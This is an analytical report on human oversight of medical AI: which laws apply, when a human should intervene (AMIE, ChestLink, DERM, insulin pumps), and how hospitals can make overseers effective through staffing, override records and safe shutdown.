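Some websites have wrongly reported that the convention is already binding. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) stated that the convention had enough ratifications and would enter into force on 1 November 2025. The article listed the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the states that had ratified it. The Dutch Treaty Database records the United Kingdom and Norway only as signatories and does not list France.

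The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch database lists 21 signatories but records a ratification only for the EU, and it gives no date of entry into force.

According to a Council of Europe notice, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council member states. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after three more months have passed. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Four more signatories therefore have to ratify. Even if they all did so before the end of December 2026, the convention could not enter into force before 1 April 2027.

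No EU country has signed separately, so the three member states will probably come from outside the EU. Switzerland signed in March 2025, and its government has decided in principle to ratify, but it must first prepare changes to Swiss law. Because a signature alone does not make the convention binding, readers who need the current position can check the Council of Europe's treaty list.

### Which rules apply now

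The table shows the position on 5 December 2026. It includes the AI Act for comparison.

| Instrument | Who is bound | When a human must act | Does it apply now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(1) and (4) | Public and private controllers, including hospitals | Before a significant decision takes effect, unless an exception applies | Yes |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Controllers that rely on a contract or explicit consent | On request, which may be after the decision | Yes |
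| Swiss Federal Act on Data Protection, Article 21 | Private controllers and federal bodies | On request, after the decision | Yes |
| EU passenger-data directive, as interpreted in *Ligue des droits humains* | Passenger information units and competent authorities | After an automated match but before any adverse measure | Yes |
| GDPR, as interpreted in *Russmedia* | Operators of online marketplaces | A check must precede publication, but software may carry it out | Yes |
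| European Convention on Human Rights, Article 8 | States, which must also protect patients in private clinics | Before treatment, to establish the patient's wishes if they are in doubt | Yes |
| Oviedo Convention | States that have ratified it, including Switzerland and Spain but not Germany | Before treatment, to inform the patient and obtain consent, except in emergencies | Yes, in those states |
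| AI convention | States and organisations that ratify it | Before or after the decision, as each party's law provides | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | During use, with the timing depending on the risk | No, from December 2027 at the earliest |

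## Choosing the point at which a human can intervene

Where the law does not settle the matter, a hospital must decide which acts have to wait for a human. It should decide act by act, because one system can do several things to a patient. The triage terminal adds new arrivals to the list and moves people up or down it, and a later version might send some of them home. Sending the wrong person home does far more damage than moving the wrong person up. For each act, the hospital can require approval, give an overseer time to veto, set limits in advance, or rely on later review.

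### Five criteria

Yu (2026) argues in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, an opinion article with no original data, that safeguards should scale with the system's authority, its clinical impact, the potential harm, reversibility, urgency and the patient's capacity to decide. A hospital can reduce most of these factors to four criteria (reversibility, severity, available time and consent), but it also needs a fifth, the number of cases, because its reviewers' time is limited.

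An act is reversible only if someone can undo it and learns in time that they should. A pharmacist can cancel a wrong order in seconds. A wrong "all clear" is just as easy to correct in the record, but the patient goes home reassured and may not come back for a year.

The hospital should judge severity by the worst plausible error as well as the typical one. Most patients whom a triage system ranks too low will come to no harm, so the average harm could look small even if one of them was having a heart attack.

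The right point for human intervention depends partly on how soon a wrong action would do harm and how long the patient can wait for the right one. With a suspicious mole, there are usually days for both, so waiting for human approval does the patient little harm. An implanted defibrillator has only seconds to act, so it cannot wait for approval.

The number of cases affects the quality of review as well as its cost. According to the review *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (2026), between 1 and 20 per cent of chest X-rays show disease. Radiologists therefore spend most of their time on normal images, which may make them more likely to miss an abnormal one.

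Consent can let the patient decide whether to accept the risk of an error, but it does not make the error less likely or less harmful. Consent has to cover the specific step. A patient who agrees that software may analyse a photograph has not necessarily agreed that software alone may end the search for cancer. As Yu points out, a right to refuse is of little use without a reasonable alternative, and unconscious patients, people with delirium and children may be unable to exercise it.

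### A rule of thumb

The following formula is an illustration, and no law or medical guideline prescribes it. Prior approval pays when

p × h × r × H > cost of review + harm of delay

- p is the chance that the act is wrong.
- h is the detection rate, the share of wrong acts that the reviewer catches.
- r is the share of the harm that later correction cannot undo.
- H is the harm a wrong act does, in the same unit as the costs.

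Suppose one act in fifty is wrong (p = 0.02), the reviewer catches 60 per cent of the errors (h = 0.6) and H is 100. If later correction can undo very little (r = 0.9), the left side is 1.08. If it can undo nearly everything (r = 0.1), the left side is 0.12. If review and delay together cost 0.5 per case, requiring approval is worthwhile for the first kind of act but not the second.

The formula includes r because, without prior approval, a later review would still repair the rest of the harm. This assumes that the review finds the error. If nobody finds it, nothing is repaired, r is effectively 1, and the left side for the supposedly reversible act rises from 0.12 to 1.2. A hospital should therefore treat errors that stay hidden like irreversible ones.

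The formula also leaves out the reviewer's mistakes. Suppose the reviewer wrongly changes 5 per cent of the correct acts and each change causes a harm of 10. This adds an expected harm of 0.98 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.49 per case, nearly half the benefit of approval in the irreversible example. A hospital can only guess at these rates until it has tested its own staff.

Even with good numbers, the formula's result should not be the only basis for the decision. The formula weighs harm to patients against costs that fall largely on the hospital, and the hospital may not disregard patients' rights simply because respecting them is expensive.

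### Acts that need a human whatever the sum says

For some acts, the law already sets the point at which a person must be involved. With limited exceptions, a patient must consent before treatment, and a person must review matches in air-passenger data and significant decisions based on health data before anyone acts on them. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, prior human review will also be required for remote biometric matches and for any act for which the provider's instructions require approval.

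British radiation law adds a requirement for X-ray reports, which has kept one of the four systems described below from working unsupervised in the United Kingdom.

### A doctor releases what the AI drafts

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviews patients by text chat. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a version designed not to give patients an individual diagnosis or treatment plan. A separate program checks each reply for such advice before the patient sees it. After the interview, AMIE writes a medical note and a draft message to the patient.

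The overseeing doctor sees the full transcript, the note and the draft message side by side. She can edit the note and the draft, then release the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. Vedadi and colleagues call this oversight "asynchronous" because the doctor need not be present during the interview. She can still intervene beforehand, since the patient receives no diagnosis until she releases the message.

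Google Research's *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* describes a study in which actors played patients in 60 scenarios, once each with the AI system AMIE, an early-career doctor, and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. All three had to withhold medical advice. AMIE's leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7 per cent of scenarios, against 63.3 per cent for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3 per cent for the doctors. Overseeing AMIE took about 40 per cent less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation in an earlier study. The paper cautions against reading too much into the comparison with clinicians, because the workflow was designed for AI.

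The doctors' edits were less successful, improving the quality of AMIE's diagnoses in about 7 per cent of scenarios and reducing it in 21.7 per cent. The doctors had a median of twelve years' experience and full power to intervene, but they were using an unfamiliar screen and could not examine patients, so doctors in a real clinic might do better.

AMIE has since talked to real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 adults chatted with it up to five days before an urgent-care appointment in Boston, after clinic staff had ruled out emergencies. This time AMIE itself told patients about possible diagnoses, while a physician watched each chat live and could stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, if the conversation might cause clinical harm, or if the patient asked.

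The supervisors stopped none of the 100 chats, though the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3 per cent. They spoke up on three occasions, once because AMIE had described a past operation as a future one. The patients' own doctors were supposed to read the transcript or a summary before the appointment, but in 16 of the 60 questionnaires they returned, about a quarter, they reported having had no chance to do so. A hospital that relied on this reading would have had no safeguard in those cases.

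The Boston study did not test whether having a doctor release AI drafts protects real patients. Palepu (2026), a research lead at Google, still described AMIE as a research system in August 2026. According to Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, the company has partnered with the US healthcare provider Included Health for a larger trial.

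### The AI reports normal X-rays alone

ChestLink, developed by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports a chest X-ray without a radiologist if it is highly confident that the image is normal. All other images go to a radiologist. Sectra's *Oxipit* describes ChestLink as the first system with a class IIb CE mark for autonomous chest X-ray analysis. Sectra, a medical imaging company, completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026.

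AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit* reports that cleared images disappear from the radiologists' worklist. Staff can follow the automatic reports on an analytics page with live updates and daily summaries, according to AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI*. They can therefore intervene in an individual case only after ChestLink has issued the report. A human has a say before the system starts work, because Oxipit first runs it on the clinic's old X-rays to estimate how many it could safely clear. The company expects ChestLink to automate 15 to 40 per cent of daily reporting.

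Oxipit (2022) publicised a Finnish study of 10,000 primary-care X-rays in which ChestLink had a sensitivity of 99.8 per cent and a specificity of 36.4 per cent. It passed almost every abnormal image to a radiologist, cleared about a third of the normal ones and missed no critical findings.

If one in ten of those X-rays had shown disease, ChestLink would have cleared about 3,280 images, two of them wrongly. A radiologist would have to read all 3,280 to have a chance of catching both errors. Under the rule of thumb, requiring a radiologist's approval is worthwhile here only if a missed finding does enormous harm. But without that approval, the two patients and the hospital would probably never learn of the errors.

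Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, suggest that radiologists re-read a random selection of the cleared images. This is sensible, but catching rare errors requires a large sample. In the example, a 5 per cent sample would include at least one of the two errors only about one time in ten. Nash and colleagues also propose letting the treating doctor ask for a radiologist's opinion. That doctor has information that the image doesn't show. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal.

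Autonomous reporting is illegal in the United Kingdom because the radiation regulations require a human operator to sign off each report, however accurate the software is. An estimated 330,000 X-rays there have been waiting more than 30 days for a report. Oxipit (2025) announced that the Vestre Viken hospital trust in Norway had agreed in June 2025 to test ChestLink in a pilot project.

### The AI discharges suspected skin-cancer referrals

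The British radiation rules prevent the health service from letting software clear an X-ray, but they do not apply to photographs of skin, so the service can let software rule out skin cancer. DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, analyses close-up photographs of moles and other marks after a GP refers the patient urgently. If it classifies the mark as benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway and receives the result with advice on when to seek help again. If it flags possible cancer or a precursor, a dermatologist reviews the case remotely.

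DERM has a CE mark in class III, the highest risk class. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* describes it as authorised to make clinical decisions on skin cancer without oversight. *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), guidance from NICE, the body that evaluates treatments for the NHS, is more cautious. It allows hospitals to use DERM for three years while they collect evidence, and asks for a human to review every patient with black or brown skin because there is little data on DERM's accuracy for them.

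When a hospital introduces DERM, NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* recommends that it consider having a clinician review DERM's assessments, and let DERM work alone only once staff have confidence in the process. Patients should give informed consent before DERM analyses their photographs. While a clinician reviews the assessments, they can stop a wrong discharge before it happens. Once DERM works alone, correction depends mainly on the patient noticing that the mole has changed and coming back.

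DERM detected 97 per cent of cancers and 95 per cent of melanomas in data from NHS services up to November 2023. The company had data on 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747 had the final outcomes and recent software version needed to calculate these rates. NICE last reviewed its guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged, but it now asks for data on DERM both with and without human review in its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies*. A version for ordinary smartphones also received a class III mark in June, according to BriefGlance's *Smartphone AI Earns Top Medical Mark to Fight Skin Cancer* (2026).

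The rule of thumb can be applied to a real system, DERM, using NICE's figures. NICE's assessors estimated that if DERM alone detects 95 per cent of cancers, human review raises this to about 98 per cent, so the reviewer catches three of every five cancers that DERM misses (h = 0.6). Of 1,000 suitable referrals, about 60 will be cancer, and DERM will miss three of them. If it recognises 42 per cent of the harmless lesions, as the company's economic model assumes, it will also correctly discharge about 395 patients. Review by NHS staff costs £8.20 per case, so checking all 398 discharges costs about £3,260 and finds 1.8 cancers on average. That is roughly £1,800 per cancer found, which seems a low cost for detecting a melanoma.

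However, reviewers at two NHS trusts overturned 40 to 50 per cent of the discharges that DERM had proposed. At that rate, 160 to 200 people in the example would stay on the urgent pathway, nearly all of them without cancer. If each cost the service a further £100 (an invented figure), the cost per cancer found would rise to nearly £12,000. Their appointments would also delay other patients. The cost-effectiveness of review therefore depends less on the reviewer's fee than on how often the reviewer is needlessly cautious.

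### Insulin within preset limits

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin throughout the day, and both too much and too little can be dangerous. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes and software adjusts the dose from a pump. A system that does this every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so nobody could approve them all.

The doctor and patient instead agree on the settings beforehand, and the software doses only within them. The patient can see the glucose readings and recent doses, receives alarms, and can stop the automatic mode at any time. At check-ups, the doctor can review the stored data and change the settings. This is the only one of the four arrangements in which the main overseer is the person whose body is affected. That works well for an informed adult who is awake, but a small child or someone unconscious from low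 blood sugar depends on other people and on the device's built-in limits.

A randomised trial of 168 people by Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, published in 2019, compared automated insulin delivery with a sensor and a pump that the patient controlled. Over six months, the share of time that participants' glucose stayed in the target range rose from 61 to 71 per cent with automation, but remained at 59 per cent without it. These closed-loop systems are on the market, and the EU's Medical Device Regulation puts them in class III.

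Many of these devices use conventional control software rather than machine learning. The German Medical Association's position paper *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Medizin* (Bundesärztekammer, 2025) describes MELISSA, a more ambitious EU research project. It aims to let a learning algorithm set both the background dose and the extra doses, using data on meals, exercise and stress. The paper welcomes automated dosing because it frees patients from having to think constantly about their illness.

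### The German Medical Assembly's demand for a doctor's release

The German Medical Assembly (Deutscher Ärztetag) has taken an increasingly strict position on AI in medicine. In *Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz (KI) in der Medizin* (2024), passed by 157 votes to 18, delegates accepted that AI may support doctors but not replace them, and warned against blindly following its recommendations. In *Anforderungen an den Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz im Gesundheitswesen aus ärztlicher Sicht* (2025), they declared that AI must not cross the line from decision support into automated decisions.

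The Deutscher Ärztetag's *Ärztliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz von KI* (2026), passed in May by 208 votes to 9 with 8 abstentions, calls on the legislature to require a responsible doctor to check and approve every medical decision with immediate diagnostic or therapeutic consequences, and to prohibit autonomous AI decisions without that approval. The resolution does not bind hospitals, but if the legislature follows it, compliance would become a condition for health insurers to pay for an AI system.

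| Arrangement | What the human sees | When the human can act | Does it satisfy the May 2026 resolution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE with a doctor's release | Transcript, note and draft message | Before the patient receives any diagnosis | Yes, if the doctor really checks |
| ChestLink | Summaries of automatic reports | After the report | No |
| DERM with a second review | Photographs and DERM's assessment | Before discharge | Yes, if a doctor does the review |
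| DERM alone | Only the cases DERM flags | After discharge, if the patient returns | No |
| Automated insulin delivery | Glucose readings, doses and alarms | Before use through the settings, and at any time during use | Only if approving the settings counts as release |

There are good reasons for the rule. It is simple enough for patients to understand and insurers to enforce, and it makes a named doctor responsible for each decision. It also prevents a hospital from gradually dropping human review because it has noticed no errors, even though the review is the step that would reveal them.

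Requiring a doctor to release every AI draft protects patients only if the doctor improves on the draft. In the AMIE simulation, doctors' edits made the diagnosis worse more often than they improved it. Human reports are not a perfect standard either. The review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (2026) cites a large study of chest X-rays in which raters found missed abnormalities in 18.5 per cent of their assessments of AI reports and 17.8 per cent of their assessments of radiologists' reports. If hospitals have too few doctors, a universal duty of release will either make patients wait longer or lead doctors to approve drafts without properly checking them.

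### Emergencies and treatment that never happens

The resolution contains no exception for emergencies. Read literally, it would forbid an insulin system from cutting the dose when a sleeping patient's glucose falls, unless a doctor released that particular change. The delegates are unlikely to have wanted this, since the German Medical Association had praised automated dosing the year before. A legislator could avoid the problem by letting doctors approve limits in advance and treating that approval as a release for urgent acts within those limits. Yu likewise argues for exceptions where disclosure or choice would delay life-saving treatment.

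Missed treatment is harder to deal with than wrong treatment because nobody may notice it. If a system gives the wrong drug, the patient may react and a nurse may see it. If DERM wrongly discharges someone with a melanoma, nothing visible happens for months, and the patient has been told that the mole is harmless. Nash and colleagues doubt that hospitals can rely on adverse event reports to discover such errors. This is the best argument for the Assembly's rule, because a doctor who checks the discharge may be the last person able to question it.

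But the rule covers only decisions that reach a doctor for release. The German Medical Association describes software that looks for brain haemorrhages on CT scans and shows the radiologist suspected cases first. When the software misses a haemorrhage, it makes no recommendation that anyone could check, and the scan waits its turn. A fixed maximum waiting time for every scan, flagged or not, would help this patient where a doctor's release would not. It would also help patients in the British X-ray backlog, who may be going without treatment because a human has not yet signed.

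A better rule would depend on how the software's action affects the patient's access to care. Software could bring a scan or a patient forward at once, as long as the patients it moves back still see someone within a fixed time. It could give urgent treatment within limits that a doctor and, where possible, the patient had approved. A doctor would have to check the case before the software discharged someone or refused treatment, unless the patient had knowingly agreed to go without the check and tests in that hospital had shown that it added too little to justify making others wait. DERM might eventually meet those conditions for some patients, but the triage terminal that sent the woman with the heart attack to the bottom of the list met none of them.

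## Giving the overseer the knowledge, time and authority to intervene

A doctor who must release a discharge protects the patient only if that doctor has time to look at the case, knows what the software tends to miss and is free to refuse. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, turn this into a definition. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they call an overseer effective if and only if four conditions hold:

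- Causal power: the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button fails this condition, and so does an override that everyone ignores.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- Self-control: the overseer can decide on any available action and carry it out. Someone who has not slept lacks self-control in this sense, and so does someone whose task is so dull that anybody's mind would wander.
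- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone the decision affects.

On this account, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible. A nurse who is not allowed to change the waiting list is therefore not an effective overseer, and she is not to blame if the list stays wrong. Similarly, in an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than participants who had one.

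Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much of each condition is enough, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool need different things. An inspector cannot check for "sufficient" knowledge, however, so a hospital has to translate the conditions into things that somebody can see or measure. For the triage terminal, that could look like this:

| Condition | What the hospital provides | What an inspector can check |
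|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An override and a stop that need nobody else's permission | Ask the nurse to move a test patient up, and time how long the list takes to change |
| Epistemic access | Training on known errors, and a view of the patient as well as the ranking | Ask the nurse what the software tends to miss, and compare the answer with the incident log |
| Self-control | A limit on cases per shift, breaks, and no competing tasks | Compare the rota with the number of cases and the time spent on each |
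| Fitting intentions | Targets that reward safety, and protection for those who override | Read the targets and appraisals, and interview nurses in confidence |

Intentions are the hardest to inspect because logs don't record them, but an inspector can still find out what the hospital rewards. AESIA also lists documents that a deployer should have ready, including a statement of how much autonomy the system has and the procedure for overseeing it at that level. The provider's manuals should describe how to interrupt the system.

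### Mistaken assumptions about systems and people

The EDPS paper of September 2025 examines twelve assumptions that organisations make when they put a person in charge of an automated system. Some concern the technology, such as the assumptions that a system will encounter only the conditions its designers planned for and that it will hand over to a human if it encounters others. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the driver died. A system that does not detect a problem will not raise an alarm, so an overseer who waits for one may intervene too late.

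Other assumptions concern the overseer's power. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could formally override it, but they had little causal power in practice because they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

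Organisations also expect overseers to make up for a system's defects. According to the EDPS, the provider of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, relied on oncologists to catch the system's errors, but many lacked the time or understanding to challenge it. The EDPS's source is a blog post, so the case is better treated as an illustration than as evidence. Explanations of a system's output do not reliably help overseers catch errors, since they can make people trust wrong advice.

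Human oversight also assumes that overseers know what to do, can do it at any moment and mean well. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver was reportedly watching a television show. Investigators also faulted Uber's design for doing too little to keep her attentive. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to recover supposed overpayments, staff were formally responsible for checking debt notices. They had the power and knowledge to stop a wrong notice, but many processed notices without proper review because management had set targets that rewarded volume.

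The EDPS chose cases in which oversight failed, so these cases cannot show how often oversight succeeds. Sterz and colleagues point to studies in which operators did catch automated errors. The EDPS cases are most useful as a list of weaknesses to look for. The EDPS proposes decent working conditions, enough time, training that includes system failures, and no penalty for overriding the system. When something goes wrong, it wants organisations to look for causes in the whole process before blaming the operator.

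The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (May 2026) lists these remedies as points an organisation can tick off. The EDPS wrote it for EU institutions and does not offer it as proof of legal compliance, but a hospital can use most of it unchanged.

### Who oversees, and how many people it takes

A hospital can assign oversight to a clinician who already works in the department or to someone who does nothing else. The clinician has medical expertise and can see the patient. But a triage nurse who also has to keep the queue moving has conflicting roles, because every patient she moves up makes someone else wait. A dedicated overseer in a control room can concentrate, but sees only what is on the screen and may soon be bored.

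The EDPS checklist says that operators should have no other tasks while they oversee, and should rotate between tasks so that they do not become too used to one. In an emergency department, nurses could take turns overseeing the list for two hours each, within sight of the waiting room and free of other duties. This combines most of the advantages, but leaves the department with one fewer nurse for other work at all times.

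Someone also has to design how the overseer intervenes. A draft guide by the Dutch data protection authority, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), addresses "designers", who set up human intervention, separately from "assessors", who carry it out. This distinction is useful because an assessor, such as a nurse, cannot fix a bad rota or a confusing screen during a shift. According to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), the authority's guidelines state that intervention should serve a practical purpose and not be merely symbolic.

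The number of overseers needed depends on the number of cases and how long each takes to review. Suppose a hospital's software raises 400 alerts in an eight-hour shift, and a proper review takes three minutes. Reviewing them all takes 20 hours, so the hospital needs 2.5 overseers for the shift. If it assigns only one, that person has 72 seconds per alert and no break.

Real shifts need more people than this. If each overseer can review for seven of the eight hours, one person can handle 140 alerts and the hospital needs three people. Alerts also arrive unevenly, and an hour with 100 alerts requires five people. A hospital that plans for the average will have too few overseers when the department is busiest and a patient is most easily overlooked.

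A careful overseer can also fail because there are too many alerts. *Many roads lead to Rome* (Van Cauwenberge, Van Biesen and colleagues, 2022) cites research showing that users ignore between 49 and 96 per cent of medication alerts that interrupt their work. The EDPS therefore recommends a maximum workload per shift. This limit stops managers from quietly cutting the time for each alert from three minutes to one, but the hospital must then decide what happens to alerts above the limit. It can call in another overseer or apply the safer option until someone is free, so that a patient whom the software would move down the list keeps her place. Raising fewer alerts also reduces the work, but then a patient who needed a human review may not get one.

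The overseer needs practice with the system's mistakes. AESIA proposes a "forced error" mode in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs. In its example, the software suggests an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice the error, mark it and enter the right dose. AESIA would allow this only in a test environment, because a planted error in live use could lead to a real one.

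The EDPS is less strict and accepts planted errors in regular work if they harm nobody and do not impair the overseers' performance. Its example is airport security, where software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and screeners learn afterwards whether they found them. A fictional patient on a live triage list could move a real one down, so a hospital should follow AESIA's rule unless it can keep the fictional patient from affecting the order. Both authorities want organisations to review the arrangements when the software changes, since an update can make earlier training obsolete.

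### What the overseer sees, and when

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) had twelve people with experience of marking computer science or psychology tests check grades given by an AI model, then asked them what they needed for the task. The participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Most of them marked the answers again and compared their grades with the AI's. Afterwards they called this inefficient, and some said they had felt frustrated, bored or useless.

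The participants wanted to know exactly what their role was and how the AI reached its grades. They also wanted to contribute something meaningful and to talk to other overseers. One participant, who looked for students who might fail because of an AI error, had a better experience than the others. Likewise, "find anyone the software may have placed dangerously low" is a better instruction for a triage nurse than "check the rankings".

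Two of the four groups then designed a screen without an "accept" button for each answer, because they felt tempted to mark everything again when they had one. This design suits a doctor who watches a list and can veto, but not a discharge that must wait for approval, since somebody has to accept or reject each case. The study also has limits for a hospital, because it involved no patients and Faas and colleagues did not test whether the new designs helped anyone catch more errors.

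If overseers cannot review everything, someone must select the cases to review. The participants wanted to see the AI's confidence in each grade so that they could start where it was lowest. Sterz and colleagues describe a more formal method, conformal prediction, in which the software produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. If the set has only one answer, that answer is used without human review, but a human chooses when there are several.

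Selecting cases by uncertainty saves time but misses errors made with high confidence. At 95 per cent, about five sets in a hundred do not contain the right answer, and if such a set has only one answer, nobody reviews it. The woman with the aching jaw might have been one of these cases, since software that has learned to look for chest pain can rate her as not urgent with high confidence. A hospital should therefore also review cases chosen by fixed rules, such as every patient over 50 with sweating and nausea, and cases chosen at random.

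The screen should also direct the overseer to information the software did not use, such as a change in how the patient looks. A button that lets patients report feeling worse would help, as would a prompt to go and see the patient.

The remaining choice is whether overseers form their own view before they see the AI's answer. Sterz and colleagues explain that this might help because a high risk score draws attention to whatever fits it, so a person who has seen the score no longer judges independently. The EDPS suggests asking overseers to decide first where time allows. This also produces a record of how often person and software disagree.

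However, judging first takes time with every patient, including the many whom the software has ranked correctly, and people tend to prefer systems that don't require it. As a compromise, a triage nurse could enter a quick priority after a first look at the patient, and only then see the software's. Experiments are needed to determine whether the order makes enough difference.

### Making and recording an override

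AESIA generally recommends that a human validate each action of a high-risk system before it takes effect, even if there are many. It does not particularly recommend letting the system act and reversing its errors later, because the harm may be hard to undo. The recommendation is stricter than Article 14 of the AI Act and does not fit every device. In AESIA's example of a smart insulin pump, a doctor validates each proposed dose. That may work for an occasional refill, but not for a pump that adjusts the dose every few minutes. AESIA presents its examples as teaching aids, and a hospital should treat this one the same way.

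Whichever arrangement the hospital chooses, AESIA wants the system to record what it proposed or did and what the human finally did. Without both entries, nobody can later judge whether an override was right, or whether the person read the proposal carefully before agreeing to it.

It is less obvious whether overseers should have to give reasons for overruling a system. Van Cauwenberge and colleagues interviewed 24 physicians at Ghent University Hospital about imaginary decision-support systems. Almost all wanted final responsibility to stay with the physician. For that, they needed to feel in charge, have some general information about the system's suggestion, and be able to overrule it at any time. But many preferred a system that required a reason before they could overrule it, which they saw as a protection against unsafe decisions.

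The interviews show what physicians think they need, and most of those interviewed had little experience with such systems. Hospitals should be concerned that feeling in control mattered more to the physicians than the control they actually had. A screen that made them feel in control could satisfy them even if their overrides came too late to help. The inspector in the table above therefore times the change to the list rather than relying on the nurse to say whether she feels in charge.

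Sterz and colleagues see the danger in requiring overseers to give reasons. Accountability can make overseers more attentive, but if they must write a report for every override and can agree with one click, a tired overseer has a reason to agree. A nurse may also have a justified suspicion that she cannot yet put into words. It is better to let the override take effect at once and ask for a brief reason afterwards, perhaps from a short list that includes "the patient looks unwell". The hospital can remove the remaining imbalance by also asking for reasons in randomly selected cases where the nurse agreed.

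### When someone overrides often

A hospital that records overrides will soon notice that some people override more often than others. It has good reason to investigate, since needless overrides can delay care for other patients, as with the skin-cancer software DERM.

The number of overrides is a poor measure of their quality. Suppose that two nurses each override 30 of 200 rankings, and that a doctor who later examines the patients agrees with 24 of the first nurse's changes and six of the second's. Their override rates are the same, but the first nurse's changes mostly protect patients, while the second's mostly delay them. A third nurse who overrides none of her 200 rankings lets ten errors through if the software is wrong in 5 per cent of cases.

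Managers who only count overrides will put pressure on the first nurse and leave the third alone, and others will learn that it is safer to agree with the system. The EDPS therefore wants overseers to be free to intervene without reprisal, and management to receive figures on error detection as well as override frequency. If a system needs frequent human intervention to work properly, the EDPS says the organisation should fix the underlying problem before using it.

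A fair procedure would examine the cases before the person. If several nurses override the same kind of ranking, the software is probably at fault. If one nurse's changes often turn out to be wrong, she needs training and, if that does not help, a different task. The hospital should apply the same procedure to people who hardly ever override. Such reviews take doctors' time. Even a fair review can make a nurse more hesitant to override, so she should know beforehand what the hospital will look at and that an honest mistake will not count against her.

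### Stopping the system safely

An override helps one patient, but if the software misreads every patient's age after an update, somebody has to stop it altogether. Article 14(4) of the AI Act requires that the overseer be able to halt the system safely. AESIA adds that the overseer must be able to deactivate it immediately, whatever its level of autonomy, and that the deployer needs a plan for restoring the service.

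The safe state after a stop depends on what the system was doing. An insulin pump should fall back to a preset basic dose. If the triage software stops, the screen should keep the last list that a nurse has checked, with new arrivals marked as unassessed. An empty screen would be dangerous, as would a list in order of arrival, which could put a patient with a sprained ankle ahead of one having a heart attack.

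After that, people have to do the software's work. If 30 patients arrive each hour and a nurse needs four minutes to assess one, the department needs two nurses for triage alone. The nurses must also still know how to assess patients without the software. The EDPS recommends periodically testing how well operators decide without the system, and it cites the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 as a warning. The autopilot disengaged when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who lacked training for this situation, lost control of the aircraft. Regular shifts without the software would keep nurses in practice, though patients would lose whatever advantage it offers on those days.

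The hospital also has to decide who may stop the system. An error may continue all night if only a senior manager has that authority. Letting any overseer stop the system means someone will occasionally stop software that was working correctly, and everyone will wait longer while nurses take over. The EDPS favours giving operators "stop-the-line" authority, a term from factory work, when they suspect a fault that affects more than one case. This is the better choice wherever nurses can take over effectively, because an unnecessary stop then only delays care, whereas failing to stop a faulty system may lead to deaths. Restarting is less urgent and can wait until a second person has checked that the fault is gone.

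### Building distrust of overseers into the hospital

All these measures help an overseer who is willing and able to do the job. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, starts from the possibility that some are not. Democracies hold elections and let courts review governments because they expect officials to fail sometimes, and citizens can trust them more as a result. Laux applies the same idea to overseers, who may lack competence or have the wrong incentives, and derives six principles from it. The article addresses mainly public institutions, but a hospital could apply them as follows:

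1. Justification: explain why the hospital uses the system, and show by tests that its overseers are effective.
2. Periodical mandates: replace the auditors who check the overseers' work from time to time, so that they do not grow too close to those they audit.
3. Collective decisions: let more than one person decide important cases.
4. Limited competence: divide powers, so that whoever runs the oversight does not also assess it.
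5. Justiciability and accountability: let patients challenge failures, in court if necessary.
6. Transparency: publish how the oversight works and how well it performs.

The obvious objection is that this costs a great deal and adds further layers of people who can also fail. Laux concedes much of this. New auditors may know less than those they replace, and groups can amplify their members' errors as well as correct them. Two people are almost always too few to gain much from pooling their judgement, so Laux suggests adding a third if that is the aim. These measures do not guarantee a system without risk.

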